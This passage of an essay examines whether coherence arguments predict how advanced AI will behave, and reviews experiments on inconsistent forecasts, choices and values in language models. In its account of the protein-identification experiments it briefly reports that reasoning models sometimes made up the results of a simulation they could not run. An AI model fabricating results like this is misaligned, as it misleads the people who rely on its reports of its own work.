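If the argument worked, people could predict something important about advanced AI before anyone built it. The argument depends on three claims, all of which critics have disputed: that breaking any axiom of expected utility theory makes an agent exploitable, that capable AI won't be exploitable, and that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility helps predict what it will do.

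Money-pump arguments don't support every axiom. Nobody has found one that forces a sure loss on an agent just because it violates continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of it. An AI that regarded some outcome as infinitely bad would behave like this. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower chance of disaster for its penny. Philosophers disagree about whether money-pump arguments support completeness. An agent that can't compare certain options may be able to avoid sure losses by remembering its past choices and refusing any trade that would complete a losing sequence.

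The claim that capable AI won't be exploitable is also too strong. Company boards face fierce competition, yet most decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans in the order X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards evidently lose little from this, or gain enough from voting to make up for it.

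Satisfying the axioms would also protect an AI less than it seems to. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still be exploited by fraudsters who give it false information, investors who know more than it does, and powerful countries that threaten it. An AI developer might therefore protect a system better by improving its knowledge of finance than by removing the last cycles from its preferences. Complete consistency also takes a lot of computation, and in many settings it is intractable.

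Self-improvement doesn't clearly favour consistency either. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to remove or reverse one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it may pay to swap C for A, which the first AI considers worse. The change may still benefit the first AI if exploiters are common, but it has to weigh that benefit against the times the successor will act against its preferences.

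The remaining claim, that expected utility maximization helps to predict behaviour, fails unless something limits what the agent might want. Someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may just want an apple in the morning, a banana at noon, a carrot at three and an apple again by evening. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Rohin Shah with the point that any history of behaviour maximizes some utility function, namely one that ranks that history above all others. Gustafsson's limit on redescription would exclude many of these functions, but applying it to an AI requires knowing what the AI has reason to care about, and the argument was attractive because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

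These objections still allow a weaker conclusion. Developers, competition and AI systems that help build other AI systems will tend to remove damaging mistakes. That should bring capable AI closer to expected utility maximization than it would otherwise be, especially in situations it meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk. This doesn't establish how close it will get or what goals it will have.

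The best defense of the original argument is that this pressure is enough. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments do show a pressure on advanced AI to become goal-directed, which means consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. This is convincing for a system that already cares about outcomes. If such a system pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, it loses by its own standards, and it has a reason to stop if it can see this and rewrite itself. The pressure may also be greater on AI than on people, since an opponent who obtained a system's code could look for its inconsistencies directly. But as AI Impacts notes, some systems may have no preferences about outcomes, and the pressure would not affect them.

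The checking threshold suggests that the pressure to repair inconsistencies is strong where stakes are high, opponents are well informed and one repair lasts for many decisions, and that it stops where the next repair would take more computation than it saves. An AI that trades every day against skilled opponents should therefore become very hard to exploit in those trades, but it could still have circular preferences about things that nobody ever offers it. Training has a similar limit, because it corrects mistakes mainly in situations like those in the training data.

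## Which of these inconsistencies do language models show?

Language models are trained to predict human writing and then to follow instructions. Neither stage requires their beliefs or choices to be consistent. Researchers have tested the models for many of the inconsistencies in the previous sections by asking related questions and comparing the answers. The models rarely choose a plainly worse option, or prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But their forecasts are often incoherent, and many of their choices depend on the order or wording of the options.

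Such an inconsistency has three main possible explanations. The model may be saving computation, in which case the inconsistency should be worst where the calculation is hard or little depends on the answer. The model may be imitating human text, in which case its errors should resemble human errors. Or the inconsistency may be an artefact of how the researchers presented the question, in which case it should appear and disappear with details of format that are unrelated to difficulty or human habits.

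A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), whether the question is easy or hard. If it has to answer with a single token, it can't think less about an easy question, as a person can. Any economy in its computation must then be in the procedure it learned in training.

### Fourteen forecasts about one stock

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how much a bookmaker could take from 15 language models by betting at the probabilities they state. It uses 100 cases, each a stock on a particular date in the second half of 2025. Each model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. The next day's return, in units of the stock's typical daily movement, could fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. Combining these ranges in every possible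 way, except none and all four, gives 14 events. One event is that the return falls in the lowest range, and another is that it falls in either of the middle two.

The model answered each of the 14 questions in a separate session, without access to its other answers, as it would if different users asked related questions. A linear program then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

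In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the two ranges together, although the first two numbers add up to only 0.7833. A bookmaker can buy a third of a unit of the bet on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611, and sell the same amount of the bet on the combined range for 0.2722. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel, and the bookmaker keeps 0.0111, or about 1.1% of the total stake. The answers are also 0.0111 away from coherence, because the smallest adjustment that makes them fit is to raise the two smaller probabilities by 0.0111 each and lower the largest by the same amount.

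The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A bookmaker could guarantee an average profit of 0.21% against it. The guaranteed profit was at least 0.1% in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 1% in six. Rounding could account for at most 0.005%. The least coherent model was Mistral Small 3.2, at 19.9%, so in an average case at least one of its 14 probabilities would have to move by about 20 percentage points for the set to be coherent. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in between.

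The models differed much less in accuracy. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although neither quality guarantees the other.

Coherence depends only on whether the answers are consistent with each other, so it can be tested even on forecasts that nobody can check yet. When asked about a single trading day two, five or ten years after the original date, GPT-OSS-120B gave answers that allowed a guaranteed profit of between 0.7% and 0.8%.

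### Why the forecasts don't fit together

The three probabilities in the example equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model apparently counted how many of the past 60 days fell in each range, and got 49 for the combined range but a total of 47 for its two parts. If so, this incoherence is a counting error.

Andrews and Sarkar ran several variations, all with GPT-OSS-120B. The model's answers became more coherent when they gave it the correct counts, and much less coherent when they told it to count the days itself and then apply its judgement. Both results are consistent with counting errors, but those can't be the only cause, because naming the company made the answers slightly less coherent and adding a news headline about it made them much less so. A headline gives the model a reason to depart from the counts, and the model then has to make matching adjustments in 14 separate sessions.

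Questions with more logical connections also produced more incoherence. In one test, the model was given the returns of two stocks and answered questions about each. Adding questions about combinations, such as one stock falling sharply while the other rises, increased the guaranteed profit by 0.24 percentage points, more than the profit in the basic test. Adding questions can never reduce the guaranteed profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely they were connected. The profit from the more connected sets was 0.10 points higher for two stocks and 0.21 points higher for two days.

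The incoherence nearly vanished when the model answered all 14 questions at once, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced the incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it. The model can therefore give coherent answers when it can see them all. In separate sessions, it resembles the earlier agent that gave incoherent chances of rain because it forgot its samples.

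The resemblance isn't exact, because that agent's errors were random and the model's mostly repeated. 95% of the model's answers were identical all five times, and averaging up to five answers to each question improved coherence only a little. Drawing more samples would do little to correct such errors. Saving computation is therefore a good explanation for the incoherence of these forecasts if it means answering each question without working out the related ones, but a poor one if it means drawing too few samples.

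Irrelevant remarks are harder to explain this way. Andrews and Sarkar tested seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, adding the same note to all 14 questions each time. Most of the notes made the answers less coherent, and the worst increased incoherence about tenfold. The largest effects came from notes in which the requester reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% or mentioned feeling optimistic. Notes about a phone battery at 70% and a cup of coffee that morning also had significant effects.

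The effect of the notes with numbers looks like anchoring, and even a small pull towards the number would make the answers inconsistent. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.16 for an event and 0.84 for its opposite. If a mention of 70% moved both answers a tenth of the way towards 0.70, they would add up to 1.04, and a bookmaker could guarantee a 2% profit. The model could have picked up this habit from human writing, or it could be treating the number as evidence, which is reasonable if the number is someone's forecast but not if it is a phone's battery level. Neither account explains the effect of mentioning coffee, which looks more like a general sensitivity to the text around a question and so suggests an artefact.

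Even if it is an artefact, it can still do harm, because real users add remarks like these all the time. But it is then unclear whose beliefs are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar say coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. Andrews suggests keeping the model in one role, such as a weather forecaster, throughout a test, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Andrews and Sarkar did this, so a change of role can't explain their results.

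### Spending that looks consistent

Language models do much better in the standard test of consistent spending. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. Depending on the task, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. A score of 1 means that some stable set of tastes could explain all 25 choices. A score of 0.95 means that tastes can explain them only if we ignore alternatives that would have saved less than 5% of the points.

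According to Andrews, GPT-3.5's average consistency score was above 0.997 for all four pairs of goods. It was more consistent than 347 Americans who did the same tasks. But its score fell significantly when Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, or offered 11 ready-made combinations instead of a free choice.

A high score on this test doesn't take much thought. Someone who always spends half their points on each good, whatever the prices, gets a perfect score, because that choice always maximizes a simple utility function (the product of the two quantities). Andrews adds that tests with two goods and a limited number of budgets may leave little room for violations. The drop with the other way of stating prices could come from saving computation, since working out a purchase then takes division instead of multiplication, or from the less familiar format.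 The published comparison can't separate these explanations. Andrews also reports Wen's 2025 finding that giving a model an expert role, such as "economist", made its spending substantially less consistent. The role doesn't change the budgets or the arithmetic, so saving computation is unlikely to explain that result.

### The order of the menu

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models choices between investment portfolios. They described each portfolio only by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. The models had to reply immediately with a single letter, A or B. For seven of the models, they could read the internal score for each letter, which shows how strongly the model leaned towards each option.

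All 12 models favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. Circular preferences were rare. They appeared in less than 5% of the relevant sets of three portfolios for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which showed them in 14%.

The order of the options mattered far more. When A and B were the same portfolio, most of the models put nearly all their probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster also gave the seven models pairs of different portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different portfolio. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of pairs they designed to be about equally attractive.

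An economical agent would behave in much this way, because taking the first option when two look equally good saves effort and loses almost nothing. Imitation explains the pattern less well, because the models differed. In the main test, six of the seven leaned towards the first option, but Gemma 4 leaned towards the second. The format may also exaggerate the effect, since answering with a single letter leaves the model no room to write out a comparison.

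The models also violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule from the red bus and blue bus example. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in both return and risk, the relative odds of choosing the original two changed. The models' average scores correspond to these odds changing by a factor of about 1.2 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model, 3 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and 15 for Gemma 4. Adding the third portfolio usually changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, but not which one it preferred.

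The effort of gathering information is a poor justification for this effect. In Matějka and McKay's model, a new option affects the choice between old ones by changing what is worth finding out, but rejecting a plainly worse portfolio takes no more information. The language models most sensitive to position also tended to be the most sensitive to the third portfolio, so Buchanan and Foster suspect that the two effects are closely related. If they are, the third portfolio's effect would depend mainly on how the menu is laid out.

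### Risk and the wording of the question

Buchanan and Foster estimated that all 12 models are risk-averse, some nearly four times as strongly as others. Risk aversion can be consistent, but it shouldn't change with the wording, so they repeated the test with a compact list and with a set of more neutral sentences. The table uses their estimates to show the return that a portfolio with a standard deviation of 30% would need for a model to rate it as highly as one that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%.

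| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 8.8% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 17.1% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 13.8% | 5.1% | 10.1% |

Gemma 4's attitude to risk is fairly stable across the three wordings. Llama 3.1 (8B) looks cautious under the original wording and almost indifferent to risk in the compact list. All three versions contain the same numbers and need the same calculation, so saving computation can't easily explain the difference. Imitation of human text could explain it only if people who write in lists take more risks than people who write in sentences. For the two smaller models, much of the measured attitude to risk seems to be an artefact of the wording.

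### Patience and deadlines

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard questionnaire with choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They fitted the hyperbola from Gabaix and Laibson's model to the answers. For people, the discount rate was about 0.013 per day, at which $100 in 30 days is worth $72 now. The models' rates were three to eight times lower, at which the same $100 is worth at least $87 now.

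The models' discount rates are lower than they should be if the models simply copied human choices. Two explanations fit these low rates. The models may copy human advice, which usually recommends patience. Or they may have less trouble than people comparing known sums on known dates, a difficulty that Enke, Graeber and Oprea's experiments suggest causes much of people's impatience.

A second test is evidence against careful calculation, at least in one small model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and in some versions added a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The model still chose the larger sum about half the time, because it was choosing by the position of the options. Raising the larger sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.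 Without a deadline, the order of the options did not affect its choice.

Changing the labels on the options also had almost no effect, which is evidence against a labelling artefact, and no obvious pattern in human writing would teach a model to choose a reward that comes too late. The most likely explanation is limited computation. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could tell from the model's internal activity what time horizon the prompt had given, so the model had encoded this information, but it had little influence on the choice. This is a limit on the model's computation but not necessarily a way of saving computation, because a better-trained model of the same size might have used the deadline. Of the 29 other models they tested, only leading commercial ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with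 a simple rule that stopped working for longer deadlines.

### Values that go out of order

An agent that prefers protecting a wetland for ten years to funding a museum should also prefer protecting the wetland permanently to funding the museum. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 statements about matters such as religion, politics and personal freedom. They wrote each statement in seven versions, from least to most desirable. They paired every version with the same 30 other statements and asked the model to choose between each pair 20 times. Making a statement more desirable should never make the model choose it less often.

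Across 16 models and settings, the choices kept the right order in 60% of cases on average, ranging from 10% to 80%. But when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. A model could therefore prefer version five to version four, but choose version four more often against some third statement.

The order failed most often for statements about religion and personal freedom, and least often for those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues argue that imprecision alone would have spread the failures evenly. They think the models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which are greater about religion than about saving lives. This is a good argument for imitation, but saving computation could produce the same pattern. Choices people disagree about are probably also closer, and Buchanan and Foster found that irrelevant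 features such as position matter most in close choices.

The scores depend partly on the method. A single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, even though a line that never falls closely fits nearly every model's choices. A model that never changes its choice passes because it has no dips. This probably helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score but responded unusually little to the differences between versions. Opus 4.6 also wrote the versions, which may have helped it too. The lowest score, 10%, was for a model without instruction training. Ajayi and colleagues used exact probabilities for that model instead of counting 20 choices, so even a tiny dip counted against it. The 97% accuracy in direct comparisons still shows that some of the inconsistency is real, but the exact percentages don't reliably rank the models.

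### Copied from people or produced by the same limits?

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) gives direct evidence that language models will copy a human bias when someone describes it to them. The researchers told GPT-4o and a Qwen model, both from 2024, about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, they said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a safe amount in one currency and a lottery that paid ten units of one or the other. They took the safe amount more often when it was in the currency people liked, though this preference weakened as it became more expensive. The models still copied when they were told only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were equal.

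Language models also copied biases that the prompt called biases. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models one of three research reviews of loss aversion, which estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The stronger the effect in the review, the more the models avoided losses in their own choices. One obvious weakness is that the prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the review, which may have led them to answer as the people in it would. All these experiments also test copying from a prompt, so they show that models can imitate biases, but not that the training text caused the biases models already have.

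*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined 32 cognitive biases and varied the two stages of training separately, by giving different pretrained models the same instruction data and repeating the later training with different random seeds. The pattern of biases depended more on pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict text, than on the instruction data, and random variation had only a small effect. This fits the idea that models imitate human biases, since most of the human writing they are trained on appears in pretraining. But a network also develops most of its routines for processing information during pretraining, so a computational shortcut could begin there too.

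*Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that people and language models share biases because both take in information in sequence, with limited access to what comes later. According to one of its theorems, removing such biases exactly takes time that grows with the factorial of the number of items, which is already about 3.6 million for ten items. Saving computation may therefore justify order effects in long lists, but not in a choice between two portfolios, where considering both orders and averaging the results only doubles the computation. Buchanan and Foster corrected their own estimates this way.

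Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, report that language-model agents satisfy Caplin and Dean's conditions for rational inattention in tasks such as detecting hate speech. Meeting these conditions doesn't show that the agents actually give anything up to get information. If people's mistakes satisfy the conditions, a model that had learned its mistakes from people could satisfy them too.

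It is hardest to tell whether a model is imitating people or saving computation when the human bias itself saves effort. If people anchor because adjustment takes effort, a model that copies them will also appear to be saving effort. A cleaner test would train two networks of the same design, one on ordinary text and one on text without signs of anchoring. If both networks anchored, imitation could not be the whole explanation.

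## Do more computation and different training remove them?

Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer choose more consistently than models that answer at once. Much of the inconsistency of models that answer at once therefore seems to come from too little computation. But reasoning models still give incoherent forecasts when they answer related questions in separate sessions. Some inconsistencies also come from what training rewards, which longer reasoning doesn't change.

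### Thinking before choosing

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on the same four axioms that Gustafsson defends. To test completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped, and counted a changed answer or a refusal to compare as a violation. To test transitivity, they asked about every pair from sets of three options. To test continuity, they offered a sure $20 against a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent model switches to the gamble once and stays with it. To test independence, they checked whether a model that preferred $30 to $20 also preferred a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, when both gambles gave $10 otherwise.

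Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more often, across several model families and sizes. The cleanest comparison uses Qwen3, because the same network can answer with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, models often chose between a gamble and a sure sum with little regard to which was worth more. With reasoning, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 switched from one to the other almost exactly where their average payoffs were equal. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same contrast from an earlier experiment, in which models without reasoning sometimes ignored probabilities completely. However, the prompt for the continuity and independence tests told the model to maximize its money, so these tests show whether it can carry out a stated goal more than whether it has stable preferences.

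Reasoning left at least one inconsistency that a trader could exploit. Tak and colleagues asked models for the highest price they would pay for goods such as a mug and the lowest price they would accept to sell them. People usually ask more to sell a thing than they would pay for it, so they miss some good trades but lose no money. Every model tested would, on average, pay more for a thing than it would ask to sell it. If a model would buy a mug for $12 and sell it for $10, a trader can sell it the mug, buy it back, and gain $2 each time.

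Reasoning also made models respond more strongly to emotional prompts. When the prompt told a model to act mildly afraid, it never gambled, however good the odds. The model may have been following an instruction rather than choosing inconsistently. Emotional prompts also reduced compliance with the axioms only modestly.

### Forecasts in separate sessions

Reasoning helps much less when a model answers related questions separately. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to eight models. One check compares the probabilities a model gives an event and its opposite, and another compares its answers to two wordings of the same question. A third tests whether the probability it gives two events together equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. A model failed a check if its answers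 were at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of the checks on rewording. Its failure rates for all ten checks, on those questions and on others based on news articles, ranged from 18% to 66%.

Newer models have the same problem. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for 30 sets of related probabilities. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, a bookmaker could exploit more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4. These rates count small inconsistencies as well as large ones, so they don't show how much money a bookmaker could make.

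Within a conversation, reasoning can make a model's beliefs nearly perfect. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the model the exact probability of each result for each class. The model then had to identify a protein by choosing experiments and updating its probabilities. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal agent's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 matched the ideal agent. In worlds too complicated for an exact formula, reasoning models identified simulation as the necessary method, but they couldn't run one and sometimes made up its results. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote the simulation and came close to the ideal answer. This sort of error clearly shrinks as computation gets easier.

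The errors between sessions could shrink too, but only if the model uses its computation differently. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts, a model could always estimate the probabilities of all four ranges first, then add those for the ranges in the question. Its answers would be consistent if the four estimates were the same in every session. But a model answering only one question gains little from the other estimates, and with many connected claims the full calculation becomes intractable.

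Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that does a small part of this work. Before it answers, it writes a related question, such as the opposite of the original, puts both to GPT-4o mini, and adjusts the two forecasts until they are consistent. Applying the procedure again to its own adjusted forecasts made them more consistent, but doubled the number of queries each time. The forecaster improved on the consistency checks it used, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

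The adjusted forecasts can fail even the consistency check that the procedure uses. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of that rewording. The procedure moves the first forecast to about 55% and the second to about 65%, so they still differ by ten points.

### Does longer reasoning make errors more random?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model makes the same error on every attempt. Suppose two models each get 60% of their answers right. One always fails the same questions in the same way, while the other has a 60% chance of getting each question right and its wrong answers vary. The first model's error is all bias, but much of the second's is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". This is unrelated to whether a model's probabilities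 are coherent, since a model that repeats the same incoherent forecasts every time has no variance.

Hägele and colleagues gave models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each at least 30 times. Errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers split the answers to each science question into a shorter and a longer half, errors in the longer half were more random, while accuracy was about the same.

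Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had the opposite effect, raising accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reducing the random share of the errors. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget leaves more room for backtracking and correction. A simple calculation shows how both findings can be true. If each step has a 2% chance of going wrong, a chain of 10 steps fails 18% of the time and a chain of 50 steps fails 64% of the time. If the model corrects nine in ten of these errors, the 50-step chain fails 9.5% of the time. Longer reasoning therefore makes answers less reliable when it only adds steps that could fail, but more reliable when the model uses it to check those steps.

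Averaging several answers also reduces random error. With o4-mini, the variance of the average was inversely proportional to the number of answers, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall, but on the hardest questions the random share of error stayed level or rose. This share can rise even when variance falls, if the rest of the error falls by a larger proportion. For example, if a small model's error is 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a larger model's is 0.15, of which 0.09 is variance, the random share rises from 25% to 60%.

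### How does a model decide when to stop?

A reasoning model produces reasoning tokens until it generates a marker that ends the reasoning. It learns when to stop through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to rewarded answers. If the reward depends only on getting the answer right, extra reasoning doesn't reduce it. Developers can add a length penalty, which lowers the reward slightly for each token. They can also offer an effort setting or a token budget, which lets the user roughly control how much the model reasons about a question.

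With a length penalty, training looks for the reasoning that is best after subtracting its cost, as in Lieder and Griffiths' formula. Here is an invented example in which a right answer earns 1 and each thousand tokens costs 0.03:

| Tokens | Chance of a right answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.57 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 0.74 |
| 4,000 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 8,000 | 90% | 0.66 |

The model should stop after 4,000 tokens, or after 1,000 on an easier question where it is already 99% sure to be right. A model that learns to tell such questions apart is metareasoning in the sense defined at the start, even if it never calculates the value of thinking further. Training has done the optimization in advance, as Russell and Subramanian's designer does.

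However, the penalty per token used in training may be wrong for a particular user. If a right answer in the example were worth ten times as much, the model should continue to 8,000 tokens, but it can't adjust for this unless the prompt or the effort setting indicates the stakes. Training also rewards each answer separately. Reasoning that only makes an answer agree with answers in other sessions earns no reward, so a length penalty trains the model to leave it out.

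Current models also misjudge how much computation a single task needs. In the protein experiments, they often used thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer. Tak and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, when choosing between $20 and $30, went back and forth at length about whether an AI can prefer money at all.

Agents that use tools can waste effort by reading too much. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that took several minutes to replace one icon on a website it had already edited many times, because it reread the site's files. They measure waste by dividing the agent's excess effort by the minimum effort needed for the task, so an agent that uses five times the minimum scores 4.

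Yin and Feng compared several methods on 121 simulated editing tasks. The one that cost least was to estimate what the task needs, make the smallest plausible edit, and look further only if a check fails. It succeeded every time and cost 85% less than reading everything first. But reading everything is a weak baseline, and the method cost only 16% less than an agent that already adapted its reading to the task. A GPT-4o agent working on a real software library also read more than it needed, though by less. Yin and Feng also cite Ares, a system that sets the effort for each step separately and used up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with similar success.

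Today's models therefore do some metareasoning, but not well enough for us to assume that their remaining inconsistencies are worth the computation saved by leaving them in place. A model that uses thousands of tokens to recheck a finished calculation could have used some of them on a related question.

### What perfect text prediction leads to

More computation also can't remove an inconsistency that training rewards. Dragonevskiy proves that predicting text perfectly can make a model inconsistent. Suppose the training text comes equally from two writers who disagree about a painting. One always calls it genuine and uses a formal style 80% of the time. The other always calls it a forgery and uses a formal style 20% of the time. The first writer then produces 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the informal ones, so a perfect predictor gives "genuine" a probability of 0.8 after a formal prompt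 and 0.2 after an informal one.

A bookmaker can sell the model a one-dollar bet on "genuine" for 80 cents in a formal session and buy the same bet from it for 20 cents in an informal one. The two bets cancel, and the bookmaker keeps 60 cents whether or not the painting is genuine, or 30 cents per dollar staked. In general, if each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two probabilities are

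$$q_{\text{formal}} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}, \qquad q_{\text{informal}} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

and they differ by ρ. A larger model or more text from the same authors only brings the predictions closer to these values. Within each style the probabilities are coherent, since "genuine" and "forgery" add up to 1. The training objective never compares the two styles, so it never penalizes the gap.

One objection is that the predictor is perfectly rational, because style is evidence about the author, and the author determines the text. Dragonevskiy accepts this but points out that a user who asks about the painting informally has given no evidence that it is a forgery. This reply seems right, because the model's probabilities are good predictions of the text and become inconsistent only when someone treats them as probabilities about the painting. The theorem covers only text prediction, so later training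 could still remove the inconsistency.

Dragonevskiy looked for such gaps by asking Qwen2.5 models the same questions in Russian and in English. A bookmaker's average guaranteed profit per dollar staked was 15 cents with 1.5 billion parameters, 2 cents with 3 billion and 6 cents with 7 billion, so it did not fall steadily with size. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but the median profit was 43 to 48 cents on mountain heights and river lengths.

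These gaps don't confirm the theorem, because Dragonevskiy found them after a test planned in advance had shown little incoherence within a single format. They also look more like ignorance than disagreement, since Russian and English writers presumably agree about which mountains are higher.

### Training against a bookmaker

Dragonevskiy tried to close such gaps by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions while losing as little as possible to a simulated bookmaker. The bookmaker could bet on a claim and its denial, or on the same claim in two formats. In the first experiment, the model became almost impossible to exploit with bets on denials, but two of the four runs failed. Dragonevskiy found that the model could avoid these losses by answering 50% to everything or by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts, and both occurred.

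The second experiment added a penalty for squared error (the Brier score) on claims whose truth was known. The table shows the guaranteed profit a bookmaker could then make per dollar staked, using the median for denials and the mean for formats.

| Training | Claim and denial | Two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 cents | 9.7 cents |
| Facts | 28.2 cents | 11.6 cents |
| Facts and squared error | 11.8 cents | 13.7 cents |
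| Facts, squared error and bookmaker | 0.15 cents | 4.1 cents |

The squared-error penalty accounts for part of the improvement on denials, but only the bookmaker reduces the gap between formats. The model trained with the bookmaker got 85% of new factual questions right, compared with 83% for the model trained only on facts, so greater coherence did not reduce accuracy. Eight of the ten runs were stable.

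Training on facts alone also made the model about five times as incoherent on a pattern that none of the training covered, in which one comparison follows from two others. When training also included the bookmaker and the squared-error penalty, incoherence on this pattern fell to less than half its level before training.

The method also worked on Phi-3.5, which is from a different model family, and most of the improvement carried over to a phrasing of denials not used in training. It was less reliable on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Bets on denials stopped being profitable, but one of the four runs lost nearly all its ability to tell true claims from false ones. Changing the weights on the penalties prevented this in four more runs, but that is too few to show whether the change works reliably.

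Some of the apparent improvement in coherence with model size is overconfidence. Even before this training, the larger Qwen2.5 model looked almost perfectly coherent within a single format, but it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for nearly everything, including invented facts that it couldn't have known. If a model is certain that every claim is true and every denial is false, a bookmaker can't guarantee a profit by combining bets on claims and their denials, however many of the claims are wrong.

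Adjusting a model's answers afterwards takes less computation than training it. On the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, moving each pair of answers to the nearest coherent values raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points when the pair was a claim and its denial, but lowered it by 3.3 points when the pair was two wordings of the same claim. The drop is consistent with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which guarantees a better Brier score but not more answers on the right side of 50%.

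### Penalties, examples and outcomes

Andrews proposes a more general version of this training, with a penalty for each standard of consistency. For probabilities, the penalty is the largest guaranteed profit from a Dutch book. For spending, it could be a money pump index or the shortfall in the consistency score that GPT-3.5 did well on. A third penalty covers choices between investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events, and is zero only if some set of probabilities and some utility function together explain all the choices. Developers could calculate all of these from the model's own answers to invented problems, without knowing the right answers. Andrews stresses that not using right answers also limits the method, because a model could pass every test with terrible beliefs and goals.

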